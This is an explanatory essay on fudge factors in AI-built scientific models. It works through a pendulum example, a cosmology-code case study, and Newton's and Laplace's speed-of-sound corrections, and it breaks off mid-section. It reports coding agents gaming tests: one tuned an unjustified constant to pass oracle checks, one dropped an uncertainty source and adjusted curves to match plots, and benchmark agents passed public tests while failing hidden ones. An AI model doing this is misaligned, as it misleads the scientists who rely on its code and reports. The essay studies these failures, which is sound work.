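# Fudge factors in AI-built scientific models, and the difference between predicting correctly and explaining correctly

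## What it means for a scientific model to pass its tests

A fudge factor is a number added to a scientific model to make its output match a target, though the number represents nothing in the theory or the world. AI systems now build scientific models, often by writing or fitting a model, comparing its output with known answers, and revising it until the two agree. They can agree because the model is right, or because the system tuned a number until the tests passed. These cases can be hard to tell apart, even when the model describes something as simple as a weight swinging on a rod.

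### A model of a pendulum

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines a model as a "description or representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, or process". This definition includes wall maps, but the models discussed here take numbers as input and produce numbers as output.

Suppose a weight hangs from a fixed point on a light rod of length L. Somebody pulls it aside to an angle θ₀, lets go, and wants to know the period T, the time the weight takes to swing across and back. Newton's laws give the equation of motion:

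θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

Here θ is the angle from the vertical at a given moment, θ″ is its acceleration, and g is the strength of gravity, about 9.81 m/s² on Earth. The equation has no solution in elementary functions, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ itself, which is nearly the same number when the angle is small (and in radians). The motion then becomes a plain sine wave, as Graber-Mitchell (2018), in *Finding the period of a simple pendulum*, derives line by line, and the period comes out as:

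T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

For a rod of one metre this gives 2π√(1/9.81) = 2.006 seconds, whatever the angle of the swing. Galileo wrongly thought this was true of real pendulums as well. At 40 degrees, or 0.698 radians, the sine is 0.643, so the pull back towards the centre is about 8% weaker than in the approximation, and the weight takes longer to return.

The true period is T₀ multiplied by a factor f that depends on the angle of release and on nothing else. Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*, writes the factor as a series:

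f(θ₀) = 1 + x²/4 + 9x⁴/64 + 25x⁶/256 + …, where x = sin(θ₀/2)

At 40 degrees, x is 0.342, and the terms add up to 1 + 0.0292 + 0.0019 + 0.0002 = 1.0313. A pendulum released at 40 degrees therefore takes about 3% longer than the textbook formula predicts.

A parameter is a number in a model whose value the equations don't specify, such as g, the local strength of gravity. Calibration means choosing a parameter's value so that the model's outputs match given data; NASA notes that it is also called "tuning". The practice is legitimate in itself. For example, a surveyor who doesn't know g can time a pendulum with a small swing, choose the value that reproduces the measured period, and check it by dropping a stone.

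### Test suites, oracles and tolerances

A test suite is a fixed set of inputs and the outputs that a program must reproduce for them. Software engineers call the trusted source of those outputs the oracle. For a pendulum program, the oracle might be Gatland's series, an older program, or a stopwatch.

Scientists often have no oracle for checking whether a program's output is correct. *Methodology for development of scientific software and test frameworks* (2022) lists this among the key problems of testing scientific code, and recommends comparing the output with that of another tool or with the results of an earlier experiment. But a new pendulum program can match an older one to the last digit, and if the older one leaves out air resistance, both will simulate a pendulum that keeps swinging after a real one would have come to rest. NASA distinguishes verification, which checks a model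 against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the real world with the model's intended use in mind.

Computers round numbers and most methods approximate, so every numerical test needs a tolerance, the largest deviation from the oracle that still counts as a pass. *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* (Lima and Arun, 2006) shows that the textbook formula is off by more than 0.1% at any amplitude above 7 degrees. The formula therefore fails at 10 degrees if the tolerance is 0.1%, but passes up to about 50 degrees if the tolerance is 5%. The right tolerance depends on how the result will be used. At 45 degrees the formula is about 4% off, which hardly matters for a single swing, but Graber-Mitchell points out that after about 13 swings the predicted pendulum and the exact one are half a period out of step.

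A badly set tolerance can let a real fault through. *ASCEND* (2026), a system of AI agents that run scientific computations, tested its oracle by planting ten defects in correct code. On the first attempt the oracle caught six. Three of the four misses were caused by faults in the planting procedure, but the fourth was a real failure of the oracle. A run had silently dropped from double to single precision, which roughly halves the number of digits a computer carries. The oracle passed it because it based its tolerance on the precision of the output instead of the precision the task required. The repaired oracle caught all ten defects. Testing only on correct code would not have revealed the problem.

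### One constant, every length

Now a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises software over many steps with little human input, has to model the pendulum. The test suite holds twenty pendulums, from ten centimetres to ten metres long, and all of them swing to 40 degrees. The tolerance is 1%.

The agent writes the textbook formula, and all twenty tests fail by the same 3%. A sound repair would go back to the equation of motion, find the step that replaced sin θ with θ, and put the missing factor f(θ₀) into the program. A quicker repair is to multiply the output by a constant and try values until the errors vanish. That search lands on 1.031:

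T = 1.031 × 2π√(L/g)

For the one-metre pendulum, the program now returns 1.031 × 2.006 = 2.068 seconds, against a true value of 2.069. For four metres, it returns 4.137 against 4.138. All twenty tests pass, each with an error of about 0.03%, but the program still does not include the fact that wide swings take longer.

A suspicious reviewer might ask for more lengths. It would not help. Divide the program's answer by the true one:

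[1.031 × 2π√(L/g)] ÷ [f(θ₀) × 2π√(L/g)] = 1.031 ÷ f(θ₀)

Length and gravity both cancel, so every test at 40 degrees would still pass if the reviewer added more lengths or changed the gravity. Only the angle remains in the expression, and the suite never varies it. The table shows the results of varying the angle, with the true factors taken from Gatland's table or summed from his series.

| Angle of release | True factor | Program's factor | Program's error |
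|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.002 | 1.031 | +2.9% |
| 30° | 1.017 | 1.031 | +1.3% |
| 40° | 1.031 | 1.031 | −0.03% |
| 45° | 1.040 | 1.031 | −0.86% |
| 60° | 1.073 | 1.031 | −3.9% |
| 90° | 1.180 | 1.031 | −13% |

At 10 degrees, the ratio of the program's period to the true period is 1.031 ÷ 1.002 = 1.029, so the program's period is about 3% too long. At 90 degrees, the ratio is 1.031 ÷ 1.180 = 0.87, so it is about 13% too short. A single test at either angle would reveal the error. The untuned formula was off by only 0.2% at 10 degrees, so the change that made every test pass also made the program's error about fifteen times larger at small swings.

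The new angle has to be far enough from the old one. With a tolerance of 1%, the constant 1.031 passes at every angle between roughly 33 and 45 degrees, so a reviewer who added tests at 35 and 45 degrees would be falsely reassured.

The reviewer needs to know the regime, which is the range of conditions over which people test or use a model. NASA uses the term "domain of validation" for the region of inputs in which a model's responses compare well with the trusted source, and notes that people can run a model outside it. The pendulum suite covers a wide range of lengths but only one angle, and a reviewer can't tell this from the number of tests.

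A tuned number can also look like an ordinary physical constant. Suppose the agent leaves the textbook formula alone and calibrates g to the same twenty pendulums. It gets 9.22 m/s², and every test passes again. The formula contains only standard quantities, but the value of g is wrong because it compensates for a missing piece of physics. Testing more pendulums at 40 degrees would not reveal the error, but timing a dropped stone would.

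Real coding agents leave gaps of this sort in the tests they write for themselves. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had AI models write finite element programs, which engineers use to compute how structures bend, vibrate and give way. They examined 249 runs in which an agent submitted finished code that failed an independent evaluation. In 73.1% of these runs, the agent's own checks covered too little of the task. In 28.5%, the agent's tests shared an error with the code they were testing, much as a programmer who believes that the angle is irrelevant would test only one. Other language models classified the failures using a codebook. Because the percentages cover only failed runs, they don't measure how often agents fail.

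### Two kinds of AI-built model

The pendulum program belongs to one of two families, the one in which the theory comes first and a coding agent writes a program to implement it. The finite element programs also belong to this family, as does the software in *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026). There, a physicist supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it wrote about 2,100 lines of code to predict how galaxies cluster. The oracle was an established program, CLASS-PT, which the new code matched to within about 1%. While writing the code, however, the agent committed a constant, 0.27, that passed every test but corresponded to nothing in the theory. According to *CAMB v2* (2026), agents also did almost all of the work on new precision settings for an older cosmology program, with a human in the loop and a fixed accuracy check as the target.

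A reader can compare the code of such programs with the theory and ask what each number stands for. Newton's equation contains no constant of 1.031. Anyone who looks for the number's derivation will find that it is the value, at one angle, of a quantity that changes with the angle.

The other family of models starts from data. A person collects measurements and chooses a flexible form, such as an equation with a few open parameters or a neural network with millions. A fitting procedure then adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the measurements. This calibration is the whole method. Nobody expects each weight in a network to correspond to a physical quantity, so asking what a particular number stands for is much less useful here.

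The usual safeguard for fitted models is to test them on held-out data, which are measurements the modeller sets aside during fitting. This can reveal that a model has memorised its examples, but it may not reveal the pendulum error. Suppose a modeller collects a thousand timings, all at 40 degrees, fits a model to eight hundred and holds back two hundred. A model that amounts to the textbook formula times 1.031 will predict those two hundred accurately, because they were taken at the same angle as the rest.

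A better test of a fitted pendulum model is to change the width of the swing. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) includes such a test for world models, AI systems that learn to predict how a scene will unfold. Two pendulums of equal length start at 15 and 30 degrees, and the wider swing should take longer by a factor of about 1.01305. Part of the score depends on how close the model comes to that ratio, and part on how much of the expected increase it reproduces. Any model that multiplies the textbook formula by a constant gives a ratio of exactly 1 and scores zero on the second part. Because that ratio is only 1.3% below the correct value, a test that measured only closeness, with a 2% tolerance, would pass the model.

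The tuned pendulum program is good enough for some purposes. A clockmaker whose pendulums all swing to 40 degrees can use it if an error of 0.03% is acceptable. But it gives a wrong answer at 90 degrees, and it doesn't explain why a wide swing takes longer. Nguyen distinguishes testing whether a program like this produces the right numbers for the inputs in the test suite from testing whether it produces them for the right reasons.

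## A correction term that passed every test in a cosmology code

Nguyen's project with Claude Code took 12 working days and 57 sessions in April 2026. The agent rebuilt CLASS-PT, a C program, as CLAX-PT. CLAX-PT uses JAX, a programming library that can calculate how a program's output changes with each of its inputs. This makes it much easier to fit a theory with many free parameters to a galaxy survey.

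The agent could check its work against CLASS-PT at any time. The comparison covered nine curves at hundreds of points, with a tolerance of 1%. Readers need to know roughly what the curves describe to see the problem with the constant 0.27, which Nguyen calls α.

### Galaxy clustering and its faded wiggles

Galaxies gather in clusters and filaments, with large voids between them. Cosmologists summarise this pattern with a power spectrum, a curve that shows how strong the clustering is at each scale. The horizontal axis is the wavenumber k, and a larger k means a smaller scale.

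In the young universe, sound waves travelled through a hot gas of particles and light. When the gas cooled, the waves stopped and left slightly more matter than average at one separation, now about 500 million light-years. This excess appears in the power spectrum as a row of small wiggles on a smooth curve. Cosmologists call the wiggles baryon acoustic oscillations, or BAO, and use them as a ruler to measure the expansion of the universe.

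The wiggles have faded because bulk flows carry matter over long distances and smear out the preferred separation, according to *Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS* (Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced CLASS-PT. A calculation that treats these flows as a small correction gets the wiggles wrong, so CLASS-PT adds up their main effect in full.

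The smearing also depends on direction. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light, and the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us changes the redshift. A flow along the line of sight therefore displaces a galaxy twice, once in space and once more on the map. A flow across the line of sight displaces it only once. Leaving out a smaller term, this is the formula for the strength of the smearing that appears in Kobayashi and Akitsu (2026), *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum*:

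Σ²(μ) = Σ² × [1 + f(2 + f)μ²]

Here μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, so it is 0 for directions across the line of sight and 1 for directions along it. The growth rate f, which measures how fast structure is growing, is about 0.5 today and was close to 1 when the universe was young. Along the line of sight the bracket equals (1 + f)². For f = 0.7 this is 2.89, so the smearing is almost three times as strong along the line of sight as across it.

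The program then multiplies the wiggles by a damping factor:

D = e^(−x′) × (1 + x′), where x′ = k²Σ²(μ)

The exponential provides the damping. The x′ in the bracket prevents double counting by cancelling the first part of the damping, which a later term in the calculation, the "one-loop" correction, already includes. The cancellation must be exact, so the coefficient of x′ has to be 1 and is not chosen or fitted.

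### Thirty-three sessions in one design

Nguyen logged 15 problems and classified each by how much help the agent had needed. By this count, the agent solved ten alone, mostly by comparing intermediate values with CLASS-PT until it found where the two programs diverged. In one case it had stored a matrix row by row for a library that reads matrices column by column, and in another it had multiplied a result by an extra factor. The physicist sped up work on two other problems by noticing that a curve had the right shape but the wrong size.

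Of the remaining three, the one that took up the most sessions concerned the angle. CLASS-PT has more than one branch for this part of the calculation, and the agent had built its program around one in which the damping could not vary with direction. For 33 of the 57 sessions it adjusted coefficients within this design, while the errors against CLASS-PT ranged from 8% to 86%. This was like trying to make the textbook pendulum formula work for wide swings by adjusting the 2π.

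Each session recorded its attempts in a shared log that later sessions read, so the agent didn't repeat coefficients it had already tried, but it kept trying new ones. The physicist eventually asked it to reconsider its choice of branch, and it still didn't change course. It redesigned the program only after the physicist pointed out that BAO damping differs by direction. The new version computes the power spectrum separately at a set of angles and then averages the results.

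According to the abstract, all three problems that the agent could not solve "evaded oracle detection". That is hard to accept for this problem, because the program was 8% to 86% off and visibly failed a test with a 1% tolerance for 33 sessions. The oracle could not identify the cause, but the failures made it clear that the program was unfinished.

Another of the three concerned a test, not the program. One of the nine curves passes through zero, and percentage error is a poor measure near zero because even a tiny difference is an enormous percentage. Nguyen acknowledges that a stricter reader could drop this item from the count. So α is the only clear case of a wrong model that passed the oracle.

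The count of ten solved problems also needs qualifying. Nguyen lists the introduction of α and its removal as separate events, and the tally in the appendix adds up only if the introduction is one of the ten problems the agent "resolved". Excluding it leaves nine faults in the program that the agent repaired on its own. That's still a good record, but an evaluation that counted passing tests would have scored the fudge factor as a success.

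### The search that gave 0.27

According to the log, the redesign dates from 8 April and α from the following day. The redesigned program was much closer to CLASS-PT, but some of its errors were still above 1%. The agent ran a grid search, trying a series of values for a coefficient, and kept 0.27, which gave the smallest error. All nine curves now passed, and the agent committed the change to the project's official code.

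The project had a written rule against fudge factors, but the agent did not treat α as a violation. This is understandable, because adjusting coefficients to match a known target had been a normal part of the work, and Nguyen lists it among the tasks the agent did well. The agent followed the same steps when it corrected a wrongly copied coefficient and when it introduced α. Each time, it changed a number, reran the tests, and saw the error shrink. The agent had found the coefficient's correct value in the theory, but α had no correct value to find, and the test results did not show this difference.

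A rule against fudge factors therefore works only if the agent can recognise one. An agent that thinks of a fudge factor as a number somebody made up can follow the rule and still commit a value that came from a systematic search and agrees with hundreds of reference points. To recognise that value as a fudge factor, the agent has to know what the theory allows. Nguyen makes a related point about CLASS-PT, that the absence of α from the reference program should have counted as evidence against α, not as a sign that the agent had found an improvement.

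The physicist rejected α in the same session, and the agent deleted it 50 minutes after introducing it. The repair took three lines. The redesigned program already looped over the angles, so the agent put the angle-dependent damping inside that loop, and no tuned parameter remained. The agent had searched for a constant even though it had known for a day that the damping varies with direction, which was the hint that had prompted the redesign.

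### Why no constant could have worked

A toy calculation, which does not reconstruct the agent's code, shows the problem with using a constant. Suppose a program ignores the angle and multiplies the wiggles by e^(−x) × (1 + αx), where x = k²Σ² and α is yet to be chosen. A correct program calculates D at every angle and averages the results. We want the α that makes the two programs agree.

Take x = 0.5 and f = 0.7. The formula for the smearing gives x′ = 0.5 × (1 + 1.89μ²), which rises from 0.5 across the line of sight to 1.445 along it. D falls from 0.910 to 0.576 over the same range, and its average over μ from 0 to 1 is 0.801. So we need:

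e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5α) = 0.801

1 + 0.5α = 0.801 ÷ 0.6065 = 1.321

α = 0.64

With α = 0.64, the simple program, which contains no angle, agrees with the correct one to within 0.1%. Next, we change the growth rate and keep x the same.

| Growth rate f | Correct average of D | α that would match it | Error in D if α stays at 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.839 | 0.77 | −4.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.801 | 0.64 | 0.0% |
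| 1.0 | 0.737 | 0.43 | +8.6% |

The value of α that works depends on f, which depends on the cosmology and on the era in which the galaxies emitted their light. If f were zero, the angle would drop out and α would have to be 1, the coefficient the theory gives. The program arrived at 0.64 instead because it adjusted α to compensate for the missing angle.

The constant also fails within the cosmology used to calibrate it, where f is 0.7. At a finer scale, where x is 1 instead of 0.5, the matching α is 0.45, and a program that keeps α at 0.64 gets D wrong by 13%.

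One number could pass at hundreds of points probably partly because of the test's tolerance. The test compares whole power spectra, and the wiggles are only a small ripple on them. Suppose the ripple, before damping, is 5% of the height of the smooth curve. The worst error in the table is 0.801 − 0.737 = 0.064, and 5% of 0.064 is about 0.3% of the total, which would pass a test with a 1% tolerance.

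Nguyen writes that α would have produced wrong predictions at any other cosmology, but gives no figures. The reasoning is sound, since a fixed number used in place of a function of f must be wrong when f changes. But in the toy calculation, the error stays below the tolerance even when f rises from 0.7 to 1.0, a far larger change than cosmologists would normally consider for galaxies of a given era. The real program gives extra weight to directions near the line of sight, and some of its nine curves measure how the clustering varies with angle, so they should be more sensitive than a plain average. Somebody could find out whether a second cosmology would have pushed the error from α past 1% by restoring the old line and running the tests.

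### Which check caught it

The abstract credits three practices with catching what the oracle missed: tests at varied parameter values, a shared log that revealed stalled work, and the rule against unphysical patches. The body of the paper gives a different account of the first two.

The project had included tests at several cosmologies from the beginning, but Nguyen states that they were not what caught α. The paper also explains that α passed because the agent had calibrated it at the same cosmology it used for testing. Both statements can be true only if the tests at other cosmologies did not run in those 50 minutes, or ran and passed, and the paper doesn't make clear which happened.

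Such tests are still worth having. CLAX-PT builds on CLAX, an earlier program that Claude wrote in much the same way, checking its results against a reference program and keeping a log as its memory. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, reports that for a while the agent tested CLAX at only one set of parameter values, which greatly reduced its chances of finding bugs.

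The log kept the agent from repeating itself, but Nguyen concedes that it could not show that the whole line of attempts was failing. The proposed remedy is to have a human review the work if five to ten sessions pass without steady improvement. Nguyen estimates that this would have flagged the wrong design at session 30 instead of session 56.

The rule did help, but only because the physicist acted on it. The paper describes the decisive step in two ways. In one passage, setting α to 0 and rerunning the tests exposed the problem. Errors then rose above 1% in "real space", the version of the calculation that uses the galaxies' true positions and so has no special line of sight. Elsewhere, Nguyen reduces the whole intervention to a question about where the number came from, namely whether 0.27 appears anywhere in CLASS-PT. The agent looked and correctly answered that it didn't.

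I think asking where α came from is a stronger check here than setting it to 0, because removing a legitimate term would also have spoiled the agreement. Setting the coefficient of x′ in the damping factor to 0, for example, would also raise the errors, even though that coefficient is correct. The test at α = 0 showed that the program needed α in order to pass, but only the question about its origin showed that nothing justified it.

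The question works especially well when the goal is to copy another program. CLASS-PT produces its output without α. If a copy needs α to produce the same output, the copy must differ from CLASS-PT somewhere else, and α is compensating for the difference. This argument holds even if CLASS-PT is wrong about the universe.

CLASS-PT does take shortcuts. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026) compares it with an independent calculation. The two agreed more closely when the comparison used the same method for separating the wiggles from the smooth curve, matched CLASS-PT's approximations for the damping, and corrected for three further subtleties in CLASS-PT. In ordinary use, the theory's free parameters, which have a derivation, unlike α, absorb most of the error from the approximate damping. When those parameters are held fixed, the deviations are significant. So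 a program that matches CLASS-PT to within 1% has inherited some of its approximations, and one place they matter is the damping of the wiggles, where α was applied.

Kobayashi and Akitsu wrote a JAX program for the same type of calculation, but their oracle was brute-force numerical integration of the equations. The program's errors were around 0.01%, a hundredth of the 1% limit that α had to meet. Integrating the equations also tests the program directly against the theory, so the comparison can't introduce shortcuts from an older program.

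### Explanatory agency

Nguyen says the agent lacked "explanatory agency," the ability to evaluate explanations as well as predictions. The agent checked whether its output matched the target, but not whether the process that produced the output made sense, as the physicist did. Nguyen argues that a graduate student who had found α = 0.27 would have grown uncomfortable with a number that had no physical meaning and would eventually have asked where it came from.

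This may be true of good students, but the project had no student to compare. The two failures also point to different deficits. With α, the agent could answer the decisive question as soon as somebody asked, because it had access to CLASS-PT and knew how to search it. A standing instruction to ask where each new number comes from might have been enough, and Nguyen proposes making this a compulsory step whenever an agent introduces a parameter. With the wrong design, the physicist did ask the agent to reconsider, but it went on as before until it received a piece of physics. A simple question could stand in for "explanatory agency" in the first case but not the second, which is odd if it is one ability.

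Nguyen acknowledges that the case can't separate the possible causes. No one compared a stuck agent given a general prompt to rethink its design with one given the physics but no pointer to the code, and one given the pointer but not the physics. The paper's main conclusion, that the design of the supervision mattered more than the capability of the model, has the same problem. To support it, one would want to change the model while keeping the supervision fixed, then change the supervision while keeping the model fixed. The project had one supervisor, one coding agent running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, and one piece of software.

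The records are also incomplete. The session transcripts were deleted before Nguyen audited the sessions, and the development log doesn't record who proposed each fix. The division of credit between physicist and agent therefore relies on the physicist's memory, with the agent's own review of the logs as a check. Two passes over the log agreed in 12 of the 15 cases on how much help the agent had needed. Nguyen marks only the two events concerning α as high confidence, so the evidence for the central episode is stronger than for the rest.

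The paper also describes α as a case of specification gaming. AI safety researchers use the term for a system that optimises a measurable stand-in for a goal until the stand-in no longer tracks the goal. Here the stand-in was the error on the test suite and the goal was a correct implementation of the theory. The description fits, but it shouldn't suggest that the agent was trying to fool anyone, since α appears openly in the development log and the agent answered honestly when the physicist asked about it. The agent could game the tests because its instructions contained both a test suite and a rule, and only the test suite could return a failure.

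### Similar repairs in other projects

The closest parallel comes from particle physics. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes two weeks of supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. The first draft looked professional, and its plots agreed with the simulations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. One plot was supposed to show the uncertainty from three sources. Claude decided that one of the three was too large, dropped it, and then adjusted the curve to look smoother.

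The central formula was wrong as well. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it, and it looked natural enough that Schwartz didn't notice at first. Standard cross-checks, such as whether the result reduces to the known answer in a simpler limit, exposed the errors. Each check turned up bugs, and Claude could carry out each one in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to run. Similarly, the agent could search CLASS-PT for α but didn't do so on its own.

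Both *Vibe physics* and the account of CLAX appeared on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude. A company has little reason to exaggerate its product's failures, so I give these reports of failure some weight. But each is one supervisor's account of one project, so we can't learn from them how often this happens.

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often this happens. It gave eight coding agents 119 repair tasks from real scientific software in 20 fields. The agents could see a set of public tests while they worked. The researchers then ran private tests, which changed things like the parameter scale, boundary conditions or input order, to check whether a repair had restored the correct scientific behavior or only satisfied the public tests.

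The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, averaged 96.64% on the public tests but passed every private test on only 47.90% of the tasks. The gap between its average scores was smaller, because it averaged 75.11% on the private tests. Another agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a perfect public score but fully solved only 42.02% of the tasks, so passing the public tests was weak evidence that a repair was complete.

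Xu and colleagues then sorted the failures by hand. One category covers repairs that treat the visible symptom or improve the public score without tracing the fault to its scientific cause, and also searches that went in the wrong direction. α would fit this category. The category accounted for only 2 of Opus 5's 58 scientific failures and 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 71. The other six agents had between 12 and 15 such failures each.

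Opus 5's low count in this category may understate how often it produces constants like α. A neighbouring category covers repairs that handle the observed case but fail to extend the same principle to new conditions, which also describes a constant that works at only one growth rate. Opus 5 had 11 failures of that kind and GPT-5.6 Sol had 19. Together, the two categories account for 13 of Opus 5's 58 failures (22%) and 32 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 71 (45%). These figures include only failures that the private tests caught, so a tuned constant that passed those tests too would count as a success.

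## What makes a correction term a fudge factor

Counting constants like α requires a way to distinguish them from the many numbers in scientific software that were fitted to data for good reasons. A correction term is anything added to or multiplied into a model to bring its output closer to a target. It is a fudge factor if its value was tuned to the target and doesn't represent anything that has been identified in the theory or the world.

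Neither condition alone is enough to make a term a fudge factor. The surveyor who calibrated g tuned it to data, but g is the strength of gravity. When a programmer adds 10⁻¹² to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero, the number stands for nothing, but the programmer hasn't tuned it to any answer.

A term can be a fudge factor even when its symbol stands for something real, because the condition applies to its value. The pendulum program, for example, used g for gravity but set it to 9.22 m/s², a number that didn't represent anything real. A term stops being a fudge factor once somebody works out what its value represents.

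A finished program seldom records how its authors chose a number, so a reviewer usually has to judge from the outside. Four questions help:

1. Does the term stand for something identifiable?
2. Can somebody fix its value without using the target?
3. Does the theory determine how the term changes with conditions?
4. Does the term behave properly in limiting cases, where the right answer is known?

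The true g is clearly not a fudge factor. It is the acceleration of a falling body, it can be measured by dropping a stone, and the law of gravitation determines how it weakens with height. If g is zero, the formula for a pendulum's period gives infinity, which is correct because a weightless pendulum never swings back.

### Newton's speed of sound

Westfall (1973), in *Newton and the Fudge Factor*, charged Isaac Newton with faking the precision of some of his best-known results. One of them was the speed of sound. Newton treated sound as a pulse of compression, whose speed depends on the pressure P and density ρ of the air:

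v = √(P/ρ)

Newton, in *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, got a number out of this with a barometer and a pendulum. Air pressure supports 30 inches of mercury, and he took mercury to be 11,890 times as dense as air. An atmosphere of uniform density would therefore be 30 × 11,890 = 356,700 inches high, or 29,725 feet. He had shown that sound covers the circumference of a circle of that radius, 186,768 feet, in the time that a pendulum of that length takes to swing across and back. A pendulum of 39.2 inches takes two seconds, and the time grows with the square root of the length, so the long one takes 190.75 seconds:

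186,768 ÷ 190.75 = 979 feet per second

The first edition of 1687 had a slightly different figure, 968 feet per second, and no corrections. It needed none because 968 was within the range of existing measurements. Finn (1964), in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, lists measurements from the previous fifty years that run from 600 to 1,470 feet per second, and Newton's own echo experiments put the speed between 920 and 1,085.

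Measurements of the speed of sound then improved. According to Acoustics Today (2009), William Derham published by far the largest set in 1708, and Newton's prediction was no longer tenable. Derham endorsed an earlier figure of 1,142 feet per second, which was 163 more than Newton had predicted. In the next edition of the *Principia*, Newton closed the gap in two steps.

Newton began with the size of the particles of air. Water is 870 times as dense as air, so if the particles are as dense as water, their centres must be about nine or ten diameters apart. Newton assumed that sound crosses a particle instantly and takes time only in the gaps. With gaps nine diameters wide, this adds a ninth:

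979 + 979/9 = 1,088

He then supposed that the atmosphere contains one part of vapour to ten parts of air, and that the vapour takes no part in the motion. Sound would then travel faster by the square root of 11/10, or about 21/20:

1,088 × 21/20 = 1,142

The agreement is exact, but the target itself was imprecise. Acoustics Today calculates that Derham's measurements over his favourite path average 1,135, give or take 28.

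The particles and the vapours both exist, so a reviewer who asked only whether the terms stood for something identifiable would have accepted them. The problem is in their values. Newton allowed the gaps between particles to be eight or nine diameters, and a gap of eight gives 1,101. He also allowed the particles to be as dense as salt, nearly twice as dense as water, which gives about 1,068. Either way, some proportion of vapour would have made up the remaining difference: about one part to thirteen of air for 1,101, or one to seven for 1,068. Nobody had measured the proportion, and in ordinary weather water vapour rarely exceeds 4% of the air.

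Newton's correction for the size of air particles also changes with density when it shouldn't. Suppose somebody compresses the air to eight times its density at the same temperature. Pressure and density rise together, so √(P/ρ) stays the same. But the particles are now five diameters apart instead of ten, which shrinks the gaps between them from nine diameters to four. The correction grows from a ninth to a quarter, and the predicted speed before the vapour correction rises from 1,088 to 1,224 feet per second. In very thin air the correction vanishes and the predicted speed falls to 979. At a constant temperature, pressure has little effect on the real speed of sound.

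Westfall called Newton's use of the particles "nothing short of deliberate fraud". Glashow, in *The Errors & Animadversions of Honest Isaac Newton*, is almost as harsh, though he grants that Newton could not have known the real cause of the discrepancy. Finn says more mildly that Newton "optimistically framed additional hypotheses". Whether a correction is a fudge factor doesn't depend on Newton's motives, and he printed both steps for anyone to check.

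### Laplace's replacement

By 1802 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had found the missing physics. Squeezing air warms it, as anyone who has used a bicycle pump knows, and warm air pushes back harder. Newton had assumed that the temperature stays constant. In a sound wave, the squeezing happens too fast for the heat to escape, so the pulse travels faster than he predicted:

v = √γ × √(P/ρ)

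Here γ is the heat needed to warm the gas by one degree while it is free to expand, divided by the heat needed while its volume is fixed. For air γ is 1.40 and its square root is 1.183. Multiplying by it raises Newton's 979 feet per second to 1,158, which is 16 more than the measured 1,142. The right correction fits the measurement worse than Newton's wrong ones did because his figure for the density of air was rough and Derham hadn't recorded the temperature.

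Unlike Newton's corrections, γ has a value for every gas, and the theory of heat determines it. In the simplest version:

γ = 1 + 2/n

where n is the number of independent ways in which a molecule can hold energy. An argon atom can only move in three directions, so n is 3 and γ is 5/3. The molecules that make up most of the air can also rotate about two axes, so n is 5 and γ is 7/5. Carbon dioxide molecules also vibrate, and at room temperature n is effectively about 6.9, which makes γ about 1.29.

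Suppose somebody had skipped the theory and multiplied Newton's formula by 1.183 because that factor worked in air. The table gives the results at 20°C, in metres per second.

| Gas | √γ | Newton's formula | Laplace's formula | Newton's formula × 1.183 | Error of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 1.183 | 290 | 343 | 343 | 0% |
| Argon | 1.291 | 247 | 319 | 292 | −8.4% |
| Carbon dioxide | 1.136 | 235 | 267 | 278 | +4.2% |

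The constant would pass tests in air at almost any ordinary temperature and pressure, because γ for air hardly changes, but it would fail in argon, which has a different γ.

Laplace's correction also gives the right result in a limiting case. If the air could shed its heat instantly, its temperature would stay constant, the factor would be 1, and Newton's formula would be right. Loudspeaker makers stuff cabinets with fibre, which absorbs heat and brings the air inside closer to this limit.

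The √γ correction had less support at first than this suggests. Laplace's assistant Jean-Baptiste Biot had no measurements of the heating, so in 1802 he worked backwards from the measured speed of sound to the heating needed to explain it. Like Newton, he had a fitted number and an explanation for it. Finn calls Biot's calculation "rather fruitless" as a check on the theory.

In 1816 Laplace calculated γ from heat measurements by François Delaroche and Jacques-Étienne Bérard. They had found that when they raised the pressure of air by 36%, the heat given off by an equal volume rose by 24%. Laplace divided 36 by 24 to get γ = 1.5, which gave a speed of sound of 345 metres per second. The measured speed was 337. The agreement was luck, because the 24% should have been 36%, and Finn concludes that Laplace had tailored his theory of heat to the faulty figure. Over the following years Laplace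 fitted the same data into two theories in three different ways.

In 1823 he used a better-supported value from Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter, who apparently used a method that two other French chemists had devised. The experimenter slightly lowers the air pressure in a glass vessel, then briefly opens a valve so that air rushes in and warms the contents by compression. After the valve is closed, the air cools and its pressure drops, and the drop shows how much it had warmed. The result, obtained without measuring sound, was γ = 1.3748, which gave a speed of sound within 1% of the latest measurement.

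In 1830 the English physicist John Herapath slipped an extra √2 under the square root at the start of a long derivation. This put 1.414 where Laplace had 1.3748 and brought the calculated speed of sound closer to the measured one. Herapath considered this a defeat for Laplace. But his number was closer to the true γ of air only by accident, and he had no reason to expect a different number in a different gas.

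### Fitted terms that are legitimate

A strict reviewer might conclude that every legitimate term passes all four questions. Some don't, and the program that contained α has several examples. Its calculation is an effective theory, one that describes large scales without describing the small ones. Cosmologists can't calculate in this way how matter behaves inside a galaxy, but that behaviour slightly affects the clustering on larger scales. They add "counterterms" to absorb the effect. For the clustering of matter, the simplest is:

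−2c²k²P(k)

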